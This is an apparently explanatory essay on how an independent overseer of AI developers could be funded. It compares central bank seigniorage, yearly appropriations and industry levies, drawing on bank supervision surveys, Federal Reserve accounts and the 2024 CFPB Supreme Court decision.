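# Paying for Independent Oversight of AI: Central Bank Income, Appropriations and Industry Levies

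## How public overseers get their money

Governments assign public bodies to supervise banks, drug makers, stock exchanges and other firms whose mistakes can harm people far outside the firm. An overseer, meaning a public or publicly mandated body that supervises firms and can act against them, has to pay inspectors, lawyers and technical staff. The money usually comes from the public budget, charges on the supervised firms, or the income a central bank earns by issuing money. Whoever controls that money can use it to control the overseer's conduct. Politicians can underfund an agency that troubles their allies, and firms that pay for their own inspections can press for lenient ones.

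Central banks largely avoid the first danger because they earn their own income. A body overseeing the developers of advanced AI would issue no currency, so it would have to get its money from politicians, from the developers, or through some arrangement that limits the influence of both. Bank supervision is a good place to start, because supervisors in different countries use all three sources and economists have compared them.

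### Three sources of money and two kinds of capture

An appropriation is a law that lets a public body spend public money for a stated purpose. A town council makes one when it votes money for restaurant inspections. A yearly appropriation runs out unless the legislature renews it, so the overseer must ask for money every year.

A levy is a compulsory charge that regulated firms pay to fund their oversight. Official documents also call it an assessment, a supervisory fee or dues. An everyday example is the annual licence fee a restaurant pays to cover the cost of its inspections.

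Seigniorage is the income a central bank earns because the money it issues costs it less than the assets it buys with that money. A banknote costs a small fraction of its face value to print, and the central bank can use it to buy a government bond that pays interest. The bank normally pays its own expenses out of this income and hands the rest to the treasury, as the US Federal Reserve does in profitable years. Money spent on examiners never reaches the treasury, so taxpayers still bear the cost of any bank supervision the central bank carries out, but they don't see it. *Who pays for banking supervision?* (Masciandaro, Nieto and Prast, 2007) describes these costs as "hidden" among the central bank's other expenses, where they are less likely to need separate approval.

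Political capture occurs when an overseer serves the short-term interests of those in office instead of its mandate. The standard example in banking is a government that presses the supervisor to keep a failing bank open because closing it would anger depositors before an election. Industry capture occurs when an overseer serves the interests of the firms it supervises instead of the public's. This can mean softer rules, special accounting treatment for a favoured firm, or forbearance (holding back from enforcement). Critics of levies often cite Washington Mutual, the American savings bank that was its supervisor's largest source of fees when it collapsed in 2008.

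Political and industry pressure can be hard to tell apart from outside, because a bank may lobby a minister who then leans on the supervisor. Masciandaro and colleagues add that officials inside the agency may also serve their own interests, by hiding a problem to protect their reputations or going easy on a bank that might one day hire them. Independence from politicians and bankers does not prevent this, and may make it worse.

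Budgetary autonomy is an overseer's power to set and obtain its budget without the yearly consent of politicians or of the firms it supervises. The definition includes firms because an agency that gains independence from the legislature can still lose it to the firms that fund it.

### Four questions to ask of any funding scheme

Knowing where the money comes from settles less than one might expect. Four questions bring out the rest:

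- Who pays? Taxpayers may pay directly, through an appropriation, or indirectly, through seigniorage. Firms pay through levies, and many schemes mix the two.
- Who sets the amount? A parliament, a finance minister or the overseer's own board may do it, or a formula may fix it in advance.
- Who can stop the money? A legislature can let an appropriation lapse, and a ministry can refuse to cover a shortfall.
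- Who checks the spending? An auditor or a parliamentary committee can examine last year's accounts without having any say over next year's total.

The people who pay for an overseer often don't decide its budget. In Sweden, when Masciandaro and colleagues studied it, firms paid for their own supervision, mainly according to the time the supervisor spent on each category of institution, but the government proposed the budget and parliament decided it. British firms also paid for the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's bank supervisor, but the agency decided its own budget. Both supervisors were industry-funded, but only in Sweden did politicians have a yearly chance to cut the total.

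The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors, found more such splits when it surveyed 82 financial authorities. France's bank supervisor is funded by contributions from the institutions it supervises, but parliament sets yearly ceilings on both its funding and its staff (EBA, 2021). Firms also cover the costs of Norway's supervisor, which still reported budgets significantly below what it had proposed and believed necessary. The Bank of Spain charges banks no levy for supervision and uses central bank revenue instead, but parliament approves its budget.

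The Central Bank of Ireland charges levies but needs the finance ministry's approval for any gap between the cost of regulation and the expected levy income. Hungary's central bank charges each bank a percentage of its risk exposure. Once that formula is set, the central bank's income rises without a vote as banks grow or take on more risk.

### Money as one part of independence

An overseer with a secure budget can still have to take orders. *Should Financial Sector Regulators Be Independent?* (Quintyn and Taylor, 2004), a pamphlet for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), divides independence into four dimensions, the last of which is funding.

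Regulatory independence is the freedom to write the technical rules, such as how much capital a bank must hold, without taking each change through a long political process. Supervisory independence is the freedom to inspect firms, punish them and withdraw their licences. Quintyn and Taylor consider it hard to guarantee, because most of this work happens out of public view and interference can be subtle. They want legal protection for individual supervisors, because some countries allow firms to sue them personally. They also want time limits on appeals, so that a bank can't wear the agency down in court.

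An agency is institutionally independent when it is separate from the executive and the legislature. This requires clear rules for appointing and, above all, dismissing senior staff, a commission of experts rather than a single head, and decisions that are as open as commercial secrecy allows. The agency's budgetary independence depends on how much the executive or the legislature controls the size and use of its budget.

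Each dimension is weak without the others. An agency with full legal power to close a bank may have too few examiners to identify which banks should be closed. A well-funded agency can hire enough examiners, but if a minister can dismiss its head at will, the head may be reluctant to act on their findings.

Quintyn and Taylor recommend that an agency funded by the government propose its own budget and justify it by objective criteria tied to market developments. They say levies reduce political interference but increase dependence on the industry, so the agency and the government should set the rates jointly. Levy income also tends to shrink in a crisis, when banks are least able to pay and supervisors have the most work, so they recommend letting agencies build up reserves. Joint rate-setting is a compromise, because using the government to limit the industry's influence brings back some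 of the political influence that levies were supposed to keep out.

Quintyn and Taylor treat political interference as the greater of the two dangers. They cite financial crises in the 1990s, including Indonesia's, where supervisors had been reluctant to act against banks with ties to President Suharto's family. Masciandaro and colleagues are not convinced that this holds in developed countries. They suggest that the right source of money may depend on local conditions, since levies look worse where banks form a powerful, well-organised lobby and public money looks worse where little restrains politicians. Their position seems more careful, because the crises Quintyn and Taylor cite came mostly from countries with weak checks on the government.

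### The 2007 survey of 90 bank supervisors

Until the mid-2000s, little was known about how countries funded bank supervision. In *Financial Governance of Banking Supervision*, a companion to their study of who pays for supervision, Masciandaro, Nieto and Prast (2007) identified the main bank supervisor in each of 90 countries and sorted them by source of money. Their "public" category includes both appropriations and seigniorage.

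| Main bank supervisor | Public money | Mixed | Levies only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank | 48 | 3 | 2 | 53 |
| Separate authority | 8 | 6 | 23 | 37 |
| All | 56 | 9 | 25 | 90 |

About nine in ten of the central banks paid for supervision with public money alone, while roughly three in five of the separate authorities relied entirely on levies. Exceptions included Hong Kong's monetary authority, which aimed to recover the full cost of supervision from licence fees, and Japan's separate supervisor, which got all its money from the central government's budget.

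The most likely explanation for the pattern is that a central bank can pay its supervisors from income it already has, whereas a new authority outside the central bank needs another source of money. In the paper's statistical model of the 90 cases, the type of agency was the strongest predictor of how it was funded. Levies were more likely in Europe and in countries where firms raise money mainly on securities markets rather than from banks. The quality of government, the size of the economy and the legal tradition made no clear difference.

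In the 76 countries with enough data, having a few dominant banks was weakly associated with less reliance on public money. The study had predicted the opposite, on the grounds that governments in such countries would fear capture. The result fits the first paper's conclusion that countries do not seem to have picked their funding schemes to prevent capture, which would make a scheme's popularity poor evidence that it works.

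The count is of limited use because its "public" column groups central banks that spend their own income with agencies that depend on a yearly vote, although the two are nearly opposites in budgetary autonomy. It also includes only one supervisor per country. Germany appears under levies because of its separate authority, BaFin, even though the German central bank shares the work and covered 94% of its own supervisory costs from seigniorage.

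Masciandaro and colleagues also looked at whom supervisors answer to, in a smaller group of countries. Of 18 separate authorities, 10 answered to the government alone, 6 to both government and parliament, and 2 to parliament alone. Among central banks, 16 answered to parliament alone, 11 to the government alone, 7 to both and 2 to neither. They infer that public funding tends to go with accountability to parliament, and levies with accountability to government. The inference is loose because it rests on a comparison between types of agency, and central banks often report to parliament on their work as a whole without a separate account of supervision. In Finland, Belgium and Slovenia, banks paid the full cost of supervision and the supervisor still answered to parliament.

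The paper reports no known theory that settles which arrangement is best. One approach is to charge whoever benefits. Depositors gain from safe banks, which argues for levies that banks pass on to customers, but society as a whole gains from financial stability, which argues for taxes. The paper sets this dispute aside because depositors and taxpayers are nearly the same people. In economic theory, the supervisor's budget would ideally depend on its performance, but performance is hard to measure. A supervisor that earned more when no bank failed would have a reason to keep unsound banks open, and no one would want to pay it by the number of banks it shut. That leaves a rule of thumb: the overseer should have enough money for its mandate, neither politicians nor firms should be able to veto that funding, and the overseer should account for what it spends.

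### Newer counts

The survey is now out of date. Britain has since moved bank supervision into its central bank. The survey listed France under public money, but by 2021 France had a supervisor funded by contributions from firms.

Later researchers have mostly counted different things. In its 2021 survey, the EBA found that most of the 82 authorities got some or all of their money from supervised firms, and that six central banks paid for bank supervision from their own revenue. Thirty-seven authorities needed a ministry, the government, parliament or some combination of these to approve their budgets. Forty-three said their own board approved the budget, but the groups overlap, and the Bank of Spain is in both. The figures are not a direct update of the 2007 table, because the authorities assessed themselves and the 82 include consumer-protection bodies and deposit insurers. A 2024 EU directive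 added an article on supervisory independence to the main banking directive, and the EBA issued guidelines on the subject in April 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA final report on guidelines on supervisory independence of competent authorities* (2026).

*Regulatory independence and financial stability* (Sowerbutts, 2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, summarises a wider index of regulators' independence, covering 98 countries from 1999 to 2019. Each additional unit of independence on the index was associated with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in the share of a bank's loans that had gone bad. But the index combines rules on appointments, rule-making and budgets, so the result can't be credited to budgets alone. *Does Regulatory and Supervisory Independence Affect Financial Stability?*, by Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, scores the budget component with a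 single yes-or-no question, whether the supervisor needs the government's approval for its budget, so an agency funded entirely by levies scores zero if a minister must approve the total.

The source of an overseer's money seems to affect how much it gets. *Under pressure* (Coelho and Guerra, 2024), a comparison of 57 jurisdictions for the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, found that supervisors who collect levies have larger budgets on average, relative to the size of the banks they oversee. Coelho and Guerra think this is because agencies often set levies by estimating what the work requires, while those that rely wholly on the government are constrained by public finances. They note that political considerations may hold levies down too.

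## The case for income of its own, as central banks have

The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) sets interest rates and supervises many of the country's banks. Congress doesn't appropriate money for either job. Few overseers have this much budgetary autonomy, and even some central banks have less. The Bank of England, for example, charges a levy to the banks it supervises. The Fed is therefore the clearest example of what an overseer gains from its own income, and of what can go wrong.

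### How the Fed earns its income

The Fed has twelve regional Reserve Banks, which hold the money and do most of the work, and a Board of Governors in Washington, which oversees them. Suppose a Reserve Bank buys a $1,000 government bond. It pays by adding $1,000 to the account that the seller's bank keeps at the Fed, and it doesn't need to have the money beforehand. The Fed collects interest on the bond but also pays the seller's bank interest on the new deposit, so it gains only the difference between the two rates.

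The gain grows when people want cash. The bank orders $1,000 in banknotes, and the Reserve Bank subtracts that amount from the bank's account. Banknotes earn no interest, so the Fed stops paying interest on the $1,000 but still collects interest on the bond. Apart from the small cost of producing the notes, all the interest on the bond is now seigniorage, and the Fed keeps earning it as long as the public holds the notes.

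The Fed pays its own costs from its income before the government gets anything. These costs include interest on deposits and short-term borrowing, as well as operating expenses such as salaries, buildings and the printing of currency. It also pays a dividend to its member commercial banks, which must by law hold stock in their Reserve Bank. The Reserve Banks may keep a small surplus, capped by law at $6.785 billion for all twelve together. In normal times, they send the rest to the Treasury every week.

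According to the Federal Reserve's (2026) accounts for the first half of 2026, the public held $2,422 billion in notes at the end of June. Over those six months, the Fed earned $84.8 billion in interest on about $6.6 trillion of securities, a return of roughly 2.6% a year. At that rate, the securities that match the notes earn about $62 billion a year. That is more than five times the Fed's operating expenses, which were $5.5 billion for the half-year, or about $11 billion a year.

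The $62 billion is an illustrative estimate. The Fed doesn't assign particular securities to particular notes, and doubling the half-year figure gives only a rough annual total, because interest income rose from $36 billion in the first quarter to $49 billion in the second. But even at half the estimated return, the notes would more than cover the Fed's running costs.

### Who controls the spending

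The Fed's income gives it autonomy largely because Congress does not have to approve each use of it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the Board charges the Reserve Banks twice a year for its estimated expenses, plus any deficit from the previous half-year. Under the same law, this money is not "Government funds or appropriated moneys", so it stays out of the yearly budget process. The Board also makes the final decision on the Reserve Banks' budgets, so its members decide what the whole system spends, including their own costs, without needing outside approval.

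Congress built this arrangement in stages. Meyers (1985), in *The Budgetary Status of the Federal Reserve System*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, traces it to the founding law of 1913. Because commercial banks had put up the Reserve Banks' capital, legislators considered the Reserve Banks outside the appropriations process, although the law taxed their profits. Congress repealed that tax in the 1930s and added the wording about appropriated money, partly to shield monetary policy and bank regulation from politics. The Fed began handing most of its profits to the Treasury in 1947. No law required this, but members of Congress had shown an interest in passing one.

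The legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown thinks the Fed's autonomy goes further than Congress authorised. In *The Institutions of Federal Reserve Independence* (2014), he describes the Fed's most unusual power as its ability to create the money it funds itself with, and he finds no statute that grants this power. His claim is compatible with the wording of the U.S. Code, which lets the Board charge the Reserve Banks but doesn't settle how the Reserve Banks get the money. He recommends that Congress clarify the point.

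A regulator that is independent of Congress can still be close to the industry it supervises. According to the Federal Reserve accounts for 2025, member banks elect six of the nine directors of each Reserve Bank, though three of those six are meant to represent the public. Paying for supervision out of seigniorage removes the banks' influence over the budget but doesn't change their role in governance.

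### Paying the bills in a loss

Having its own income helps an institution most in financially bad years, and the Fed has recently had several. It had bought trillions of dollars of long-term bonds when interest rates were low. When it raised rates from 2022 to fight inflation, the interest it owed on deposits rose immediately, while most of its bonds kept paying the old rates. In the first half of 2025, it was still paying 4.25% on its short-term borrowing and earning about 2.4% on its Treasury securities.

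| Reserve Banks, $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest earned | 77.3 | 84.8 |
| Interest paid | 89.1 | 65.4 |
| Other income, net | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Operating expenses | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Profit or loss | −13.8 | 14.1 |
| Cash sent to the Treasury | 3.2 | 5.2 |

The Reserve Banks lost $13.8 billion in the first half of 2025 and still paid $4.9 billion of operating expenses. In 2024 they lost $77.6 billion and paid $9.9 billion of expenses. The Fed didn't have to ask Congress for a rescue in either year. It can't run out of dollars, because it pays salaries and suppliers the same way it buys bonds, by adding money to a bank's account.

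The notes, whose income could pay for supervision, remained profitable throughout. The method used above puts that income at about $27 billion for the first half of 2025, more than five times the operating expenses. The loss came from monetary policy, because the Fed paid about $39 billion more in interest than it received on the rest of its balance sheet.

The Fed records its losses as a deferred asset, a running total that future profits must cover before it pays the Treasury again. It began doing so in the autumn of 2022, when it first suspended its weekly payments. The total reached $243.5 billion at the end of 2025 and fell to $235.5 billion by June 2026 as profits returned. The Treasury still received some cash, because certain Reserve Banks had earnings to pass on while the system as a whole was in deficit. At the pace of the first half of 2026, the Fed would need almost fifteen years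 to clear the balance, but that estimate is unreliable because nine-tenths of the profit came in the second quarter.

"Asset" is a loose term for it, since nobody owes the Fed this money. A commercial company would have to subtract such losses from its capital. If the Fed had done so in June 2026, its reported capital of $47.7 billion would have become a shortfall of about $188 billion. It can avoid this because the Board writes the accounting rules for the Reserve Banks, and the outside auditor, KPMG, judged the 2025 accounts by those rules. The treatment is defensible for an institution that can't go bankrupt in its own currency. Taxpayers bear the loss the same way they bear the cost of supervision, through money the Treasury never receives, so neither is visible to them.

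No other kind of overseer could survive losses on this scale unaided. Congress could give an AI overseer the same legal wording about appropriated money and a similar power to set its own budget, but when its income fell short, the overseer would need savings, a guaranteed source of outside money, or a share of another institution's seigniorage. Congress has used the last option for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which received $221 million from the Reserve Banks in the first half of 2026.

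### Why advocates want the budget out of reach

The best argument for the arrangement is that no outsider can use the budget to punish a decision. Conti-Brown argues in his book *The Power and Independence of the Federal Reserve* that if the Fed had to get its money from Congress, the concessions Congress could demand would amount to letting members of Congress run monetary policy. The lawyer Adam White reviewed the book in Notice & Comment's *The Fed Knows Prices, But the Founders Knew Real Values*.

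The argument depends on what happens when Congress does nothing. A yearly appropriation lapses without a new law, so a group of legislators large enough to hold up the bill can bargain over the agency's decisions without winning a vote on them. The agency may give way in advance to avoid the fight. The Fed's money, by contrast, keeps coming unless Congress passes a law to stop it. To cut it off, opponents of a rate rise would need a majority in both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

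Setting interest rates is a good case for this protection, because the right decision is often unpopular. According to Meyers, the main aim of monetary policy until the end of the Second World War was to keep rates low so that the Treasury could borrow cheaply. Once the Fed became responsible for keeping prices stable, it sometimes had to choose rates that neither the president nor Congress would welcome, and the case for a separate budget grew stronger. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that often calls for more scrutiny of federal agencies, also regards self-funding as key to the Fed's independence.

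The protection depends on the law that grants it. Another review of the book in Notice & Comment describes the Fed's budgetary autonomy as a gift from Congress, or at least something Congress has tolerated. Congress has also taken the Fed's money without touching its budget. In 2015 the House of Representatives voted to draw $16.3 billion from the Fed's surplus to help pay for roads, which former Fed chairman Ben Bernanke called "budgetary sleight of hand", according to The Fiscal Times' *Looks Like Congress Can’t Stand the Idea of an Independent Federal Reserve*. Congress drew on the surplus again for a budget deal in 2018.

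This did the Fed little harm, because it doesn't need savings to pay its bills. Its permitted surplus of $6.785 billion would cover only about seven months of operating expenses. An overseer that relied on a reserve fund to get through lean years would be more vulnerable, because a legislature short of money would be tempted to take a large fund with no immediate use.

### Does the argument cover regulation?

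White objects that Conti-Brown's argument, which concerns monetary policy, gives no reason to exempt the Fed's regulatory work from the budget process. A rule about how much risk a bank may take is much like a rule about how much a factory may pollute, and Congress sets the Environmental Protection Agency's budget every year. White asks why, if the Fed can't separate its two roles, the regulatory one shouldn't move to an agency that Congress funds.

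Representative Warren Davidson introduced a bill in March 2025 that, according to the summary on congress.wiki (2025), would fund the Fed's administrative costs through yearly appropriations, except those for monetary policy, and have the Fed charge fees to repay the government. The bill went to the House Committee on Financial Services.

White's objection matters a great deal for AI because an AI overseer would do only regulatory work, so the argument for setting interest rates independently doesn't apply to it. Its supporters would have to show that politicians are also tempted to interfere with enforcement. There is decent evidence of this for banks. Quintyn and Taylor cite leniency toward well-connected banks in Indonesia, which had nothing to do with setting interest rates. Budgetary autonomy would help a supervisor who wanted to act against a politically connected firm.

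But regulators also decide how much risk the public should bear and what firms should pay to reduce it. These are partly questions of values, on which elected politicians have a stronger claim to be heard. The argument from punishment therefore seems to apply better to decisions about individual cases, such as whether to inspect or penalise a particular firm, than to writing general rules. The two are hard to fund separately, because the same staff often do both.

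### Spending without a ceiling

Because the Fed funds itself, there is "less congressional and executive input into and oversight of its actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Independence*. Levin and Skinner (2024), in *Central Bank Undersight*, consider this loss of oversight a constitutional matter. The Constitution gave Congress the power to regulate the value of money, so in their view Congress has a duty to watch closely how the Fed uses that power.

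One worry is that an agency with its own income might waste money. The Fed's income far exceeds its running costs in a normal year, and its managers must hand any savings to the Treasury. They don't have to choose between a new building and more examiners, as they would with a fixed budget.

For a long time there was little sign that the Fed had abused this freedom. Meyers compared its spending from 1979 to 1983 with that of agencies doing similar work and found that it was not significantly greater, which suggested that the Fed was restraining itself. He called the review limited, and it is now more than forty years old.

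The renovation of the Fed's headquarters is a less favorable example. The law lets the Board build whatever is suitable "in its judgment" and gives it sole control of its buildings. In February 2020 it approved $1.317 billion to renovate two of them. By December 2024 the budget had risen to $2.381 billion, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Eccles-1951 Renovation Project Management and Construction Costs* (2026). The construction budget alone had more than doubled, from $921 million to $2.018 billion.

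The inspector general blamed much of the increase on management. The Board chose a type of contract that lets the builder agree to a maximum price and bear any costs above it, but the Board never fixed that price. It got its first estimate for the whole construction project nearly four years after it awarded the contract. It set no overall cost limit, and it kept describing the project as "on track" in quarterly progress reports without a fixed budget or schedule to measure it against.

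Inflation, asbestos and demands from review bodies also raised costs. So did a late switch from open-plan to closed offices, according to *Fed watchdog finds no crimes in $2.4B building renovation, only mismanagement* (Rugaber, Associated Press, 2026). The marble and private elevators that critics focused on added little to the total.

The Board had overrun a budget before. Its earlier renovation of the Martin building took eleven years and cost $454 million against a 2012 estimate of $203 million. The Board picked the new type of contract to avoid a repeat, but the Office of Inspector General found that many of the same problems came back. A single overrun might be bad luck, but the repetition is fairly good evidence of weak discipline. It doesn't prove that a yearly vote would have prevented the later overrun, since large public buildings often go over budget whoever pays for them. But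 a legislature would probably have asked for a total cost before construction began, which the Board failed to do.

The dispute also shows how politicians can put pressure on an overseer whose budget they can't cut. The Trump administration wanted lower interest rates and made the building a main part of its campaign against the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell. The Justice Department then opened a criminal investigation into whether Powell had lied to a Senate committee about the project. A judge threw out the subpoenas, and prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026. The inspector general later found no reason to suspect a crime. Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, has handed the project to the agency that manages most federal buildings.

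Budgetary autonomy protected the Fed's money but left its officials open to attack, and careless spending gave their opponents grounds for it. An overseer with its own income has, if anything, more reason than others to let outsiders inspect its accounts. Meyers distinguishes several ways to do this. Congress could require the Fed to publish its full finances in the federal budget, which would let the public compare it with other agencies while leaving the Board free to decide what to spend. Committees could hold yearly hearings on its budget, as a Senate committee did from 1977 to 1980. Requiring advance approval of spending would reduce independence the most and might save little, so it seems a poor choice if publication and hearings can serve the same purpose.

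### When an overseer minds its own profits

A central bank's job is to keep prices and the financial system stable, and it isn't supposed to care whether it makes money. A loss does it no direct harm if it can cover the loss from later profits. If central banks were indifferent to profit, small losses would be about as common as small profits.

Goncharov, Ioannidou and Schmalz (2023), in *(Why) Do Central Banks Care about Their Profits?*, checked this against the accounts of central banks in 155 countries from 1992 to 2014. Among yearly profits and losses within 0.3% of a bank's total assets, profits outnumbered losses by roughly six to one. The jump in frequency at zero was sharper than at any of the 500 other randomly chosen points where they ran the same statistical test.

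Goncharov and colleagues still found the jump after removing the 57 central banks that had never reported a loss. They ran this test because some central banks pay no interest on deposits and take few risks, so they can hardly make a loss, and including them would produce many small profits without any manipulation. The jump also appeared among the banks whose profits swung most from year to year, which clearly could lose money.

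The main tool seems to have been provisions, the sums a bank sets aside against future losses. A central bank heading for a small loss can set aside less and report a small profit. The jump was much weaker in the figures before provisions. It was larger where political pressure was greater and where the governor could be reappointed, which suggests that central bankers feared how politicians would react to a loss.

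Adjusting provisions to avoid reporting a loss is mostly harmless, but there is weaker evidence that central banks also adjust policy, which would be harmful. Central banks with small profits had higher inflation and lower interest rates than those with small losses. Some of the banks with small profits may have put off raising rates because they would have had to pay more on deposits. High inflation could also make central bankers more anxious about reporting a loss without affecting their policy decisions. Goncharov and colleagues call the interest-rate results exploratory.

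The study offers little evidence about the Fed in particular, since none of its ten American observations fell near zero. The Fed's history is mixed. In their history of American money, Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz thought fear of losses was one reason the Fed did too little at the start of the Great Depression. Yet from 2022 the Fed raised rates sharply even though this led to the largest losses in its history, and it reported them. The deferred asset probably made that easier, because it kept the losses from showing up as negative capital.

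The Fed could ignore its profits because a loss had no effect on its ability to pay its staff. An overseer that relied on its own earnings and couldn't create money would have to employ fewer inspectors if its income fell, so its managers would have a much stronger reason to favour decisions that keep the income up.

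## The case for yearly appropriations by the legislature

An overseer funded by a yearly vote has no earnings, so it has no reason to bend its decisions to protect them. It must instead satisfy the legislators who vote, which critics of self-funding consider an advantage. An overseer's unelected officials can fine firms, ban their products and sometimes close them. The critics argue that anyone with such power should regularly have to ask elected representatives for the money to use it.

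### Why the asking matters

A legislature loses much of its control over an agency once it has created it. Wall (2017), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, explains that Congress often gives an agency general goals and some tools, and leaves it to work out the details. The agency then does some things that most members of a later Congress dislike, but they may find it hard to change the law because the agency's supporters only have to block the new bill. Under a yearly budget, the agency needs a majority to keep operating, so its opponents only have to block the funding.

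Yearly appropriations give legislators the bargaining power that Conti-Brown feared they would use over interest rates. Supporters of appropriations consider that power ordinary democratic control when a regulator writes rules on Congress's behalf. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (Bagenstos, 2026) describes the yearly process and continuing congressional oversight as the main check on the executive that American spending law assumes. Courts rarely intervene. Government lawyers and budget officers hold their agencies to what Congress expected, because Congress could otherwise cut the agencies' funding or impose new restrictions the following year.

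The argument for yearly appropriations is much older than the modern agency. Medieval English kings lived largely on their own income from crown lands, customs duties and feudal dues, so they could govern with little interference from Parliament. By the seventeenth century this income no longer covered their costs, and when James I and Charles I asked for new taxes, the House of Commons demanded concessions. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament took away what remained of the crown's hereditary revenue and began granting money for limited periods and stated purposes. Supporters of yearly appropriations see an agency with its own income as a small step back toward the medieval arrangement.

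### What a yearly vote lets a legislature do

Appropriations acts set an amount, a purpose and a period. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Appropriations Process* that the executive generally may not spend more or less than that amount, or use it for another purpose. Another law requires agencies to deposit any money they receive into the Treasury. This keeps them dependent on Congress for permission to spend, according to the same service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*.

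Legislators can use an agency's yearly budget request to question its leaders in public. In June 2025 Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, appeared before a Senate subcommittee to defend his budget. In his written statement, *Testimony Before the United States Senate Appropriations Subcommittee* (2025), he reported a 15% fall in staff and a software error that had exposed confidential data from investment funds. He also asked for permission to close an office that worked on financial technology.

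Congress can also direct how an agency spends its money. In 2006 it required the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which supervised the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to spend at least 80% of its budget on examining them and checking their capital. A condition like this stops an overseer from neglecting inspections to fund a large headquarters staff.

A rider is a clause in a spending bill that forbids a particular use of the money. The agency keeps its legal power but can't pay anyone to exercise it, so opponents of a rule can disable it without repealing the law behind it. The House's spending bill for 2027 has a rider that would stop the SEC from implementing the Consolidated Audit Trail, a system for tracking trades, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Financial Services and General Government*. But riders are much easier to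 propose than to pass. The Democrats also complain that the bill revives riders that failed to reach the final version several years in a row.

As a last resort, the legislature can refuse the money. This is crude, because it stops useful work along with whatever the legislators object to, as the government shutdown of 2025 did across many agencies. A legislature can also do damage just by missing its deadline. It then usually passes a stopgap law that continues the old budget for a few weeks or months, and an agency that needs to grow can't hire.

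An appropriation should protect an overseer from the executive, since the law does not let a president simply leave the money unspent. That protection has weakened. Metzger (2021), in *Taking Appropriations Seriously*, warned that the executive could break spending laws with few legal consequences. *Appropriations Presidentialism* (2025) describes a president who delays, cancels and attaches conditions to spending on an unprecedented scale. An overseer that depends on a yearly vote may now need the president's goodwill as well as Congress's. This somewhat weakens the democratic case, which assumes that the legislature's decision will be carried out.

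### The Supreme Court case of 2024

The argument reached the Supreme Court in a dispute over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending. Congress created the bureau after the 2008 financial crisis and let its director take from the Federal Reserve's earnings whatever was "reasonably necessary" for its work. The yearly limit was 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. In fiscal year 2022 the limit was about $734 million and the bureau took $641.5 million, according to a Harvard Law Review comment, *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Ass'n of America* (2024). The bureau may keep and invest what it doesn't spend. The law's drafters said openly that they wanted to stop future legislators from using the budget to control the bureau.

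In 2017 the bureau issued a rule on payday loans, and lenders' associations sued. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law, and the associations argued that a permanent right to take money from the Fed did not count as one. A federal appeals court agreed and threw out the rule, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision seven to two. Barnett and Blackman (2024) reprint the main parts of the opinions in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America*.

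Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, held that an appropriation is a law authorising spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. The bureau's law names the Fed's earnings as the source and the bureau's expenses in doing its job as the purpose. Thomas took this definition from dictionaries and legislative practice around the time the Constitution was written. For example, the first Congress let customs officers live on fees and commissions and let the Post Office pay its costs out of postage, without a yearly vote for either.

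The associations complained that the bureau chose its own budget. Thomas answered that Congress had set the budget by capping it, and that early laws often let officials spend any sum up to a stated maximum. The associations also objected that the funding had no end date. Thomas noted that the Constitution limits army appropriations to two years but sets no such limit for other purposes, which suggested to him that Congress may make other appropriations permanent. The associations warned that Congress could fund every civilian agency this way. He replied that they had offered no theory of the Appropriations Clause that would require a law to do more than identify a source of money and a purpose for spending it.

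Justice Elena Kagan agreed and, with three colleagues, added that Congress had continued the practice after the founding era, using lump sums, permanent appropriations and unusual sources of money for more than two hundred years.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented, writing that the bureau had financial autonomy that "a Stuart king would envy". He considered "appropriation" a technical term whose meaning came from Parliament's long struggle with the crown, and he thought it required the legislature to control both where money comes from and how officials use it. He also objected to judging the bureau's funding one feature at a time. Other agencies have permanent funding, choose their own budgets or keep a surplus, but he found none that did all three with money from another self-funding institution.

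Alito's most practical point was that a president could press the bureau's director to request a particular sum and spend it in a particular way, because the Court had ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the director at will. Congress had no yearly vote to respond with. Taking an overseer out of the legislature's budget may therefore give the executive control over it instead of freeing it from politics.

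The Harvard Law Review comment argues that the result depended on how broadly each justice described the funding scheme. Thomas divided it into parts and described them in general terms, which made eighteenth-century parallels easy to find. One of these, the Post Office, was funded by payments for its own services, not by the profits of a central bank. The criticism seems fair, but Alito's method also has a problem, because almost any new design will fail if every combination of features needs a precedent.

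### What remains a matter of choice

The decision settles that Congress may fund an overseer permanently, outside the yearly budget, and let its head choose the amount up to a limit. It is less certain that a scheme without a limit would be lawful, because Thomas relied on the limit to answer the complaint that the agency chose its own budget.

A permanent levy on AI developers would probably pass his test if the law named the levy as the source and the overseer's work as the purpose. It might even have satisfied Alito, who distinguished the bureau from several bank regulators because they charge fees to the firms they regulate or serve. He was much less willing to copy the Fed's funding, which he called a special arrangement sanctioned by history that should not be a model for other bodies.

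None of this makes permanent funding a good idea. Thomas described the question before him as narrow, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that recognising Congress's reasons for the design did not mean endorsing them. Zywicki (2025) thinks the Court also got the law wrong, and should have protected Congress's power over money as it had protected the separation of powers in earlier cases. But his side doesn't need to win in court, because a legislature that may give up its yearly vote can also keep it or take it back. The bureau's funding was in dispute again in 2025 and 2026.

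### When firms lobby the people who vote

The main reply to the democratic argument is that the public rarely takes part when legislators write a budget. Firms can lobby the members who vote on their overseer's funding, with a new chance every year, and political control then becomes a way for industry to capture the overseer.

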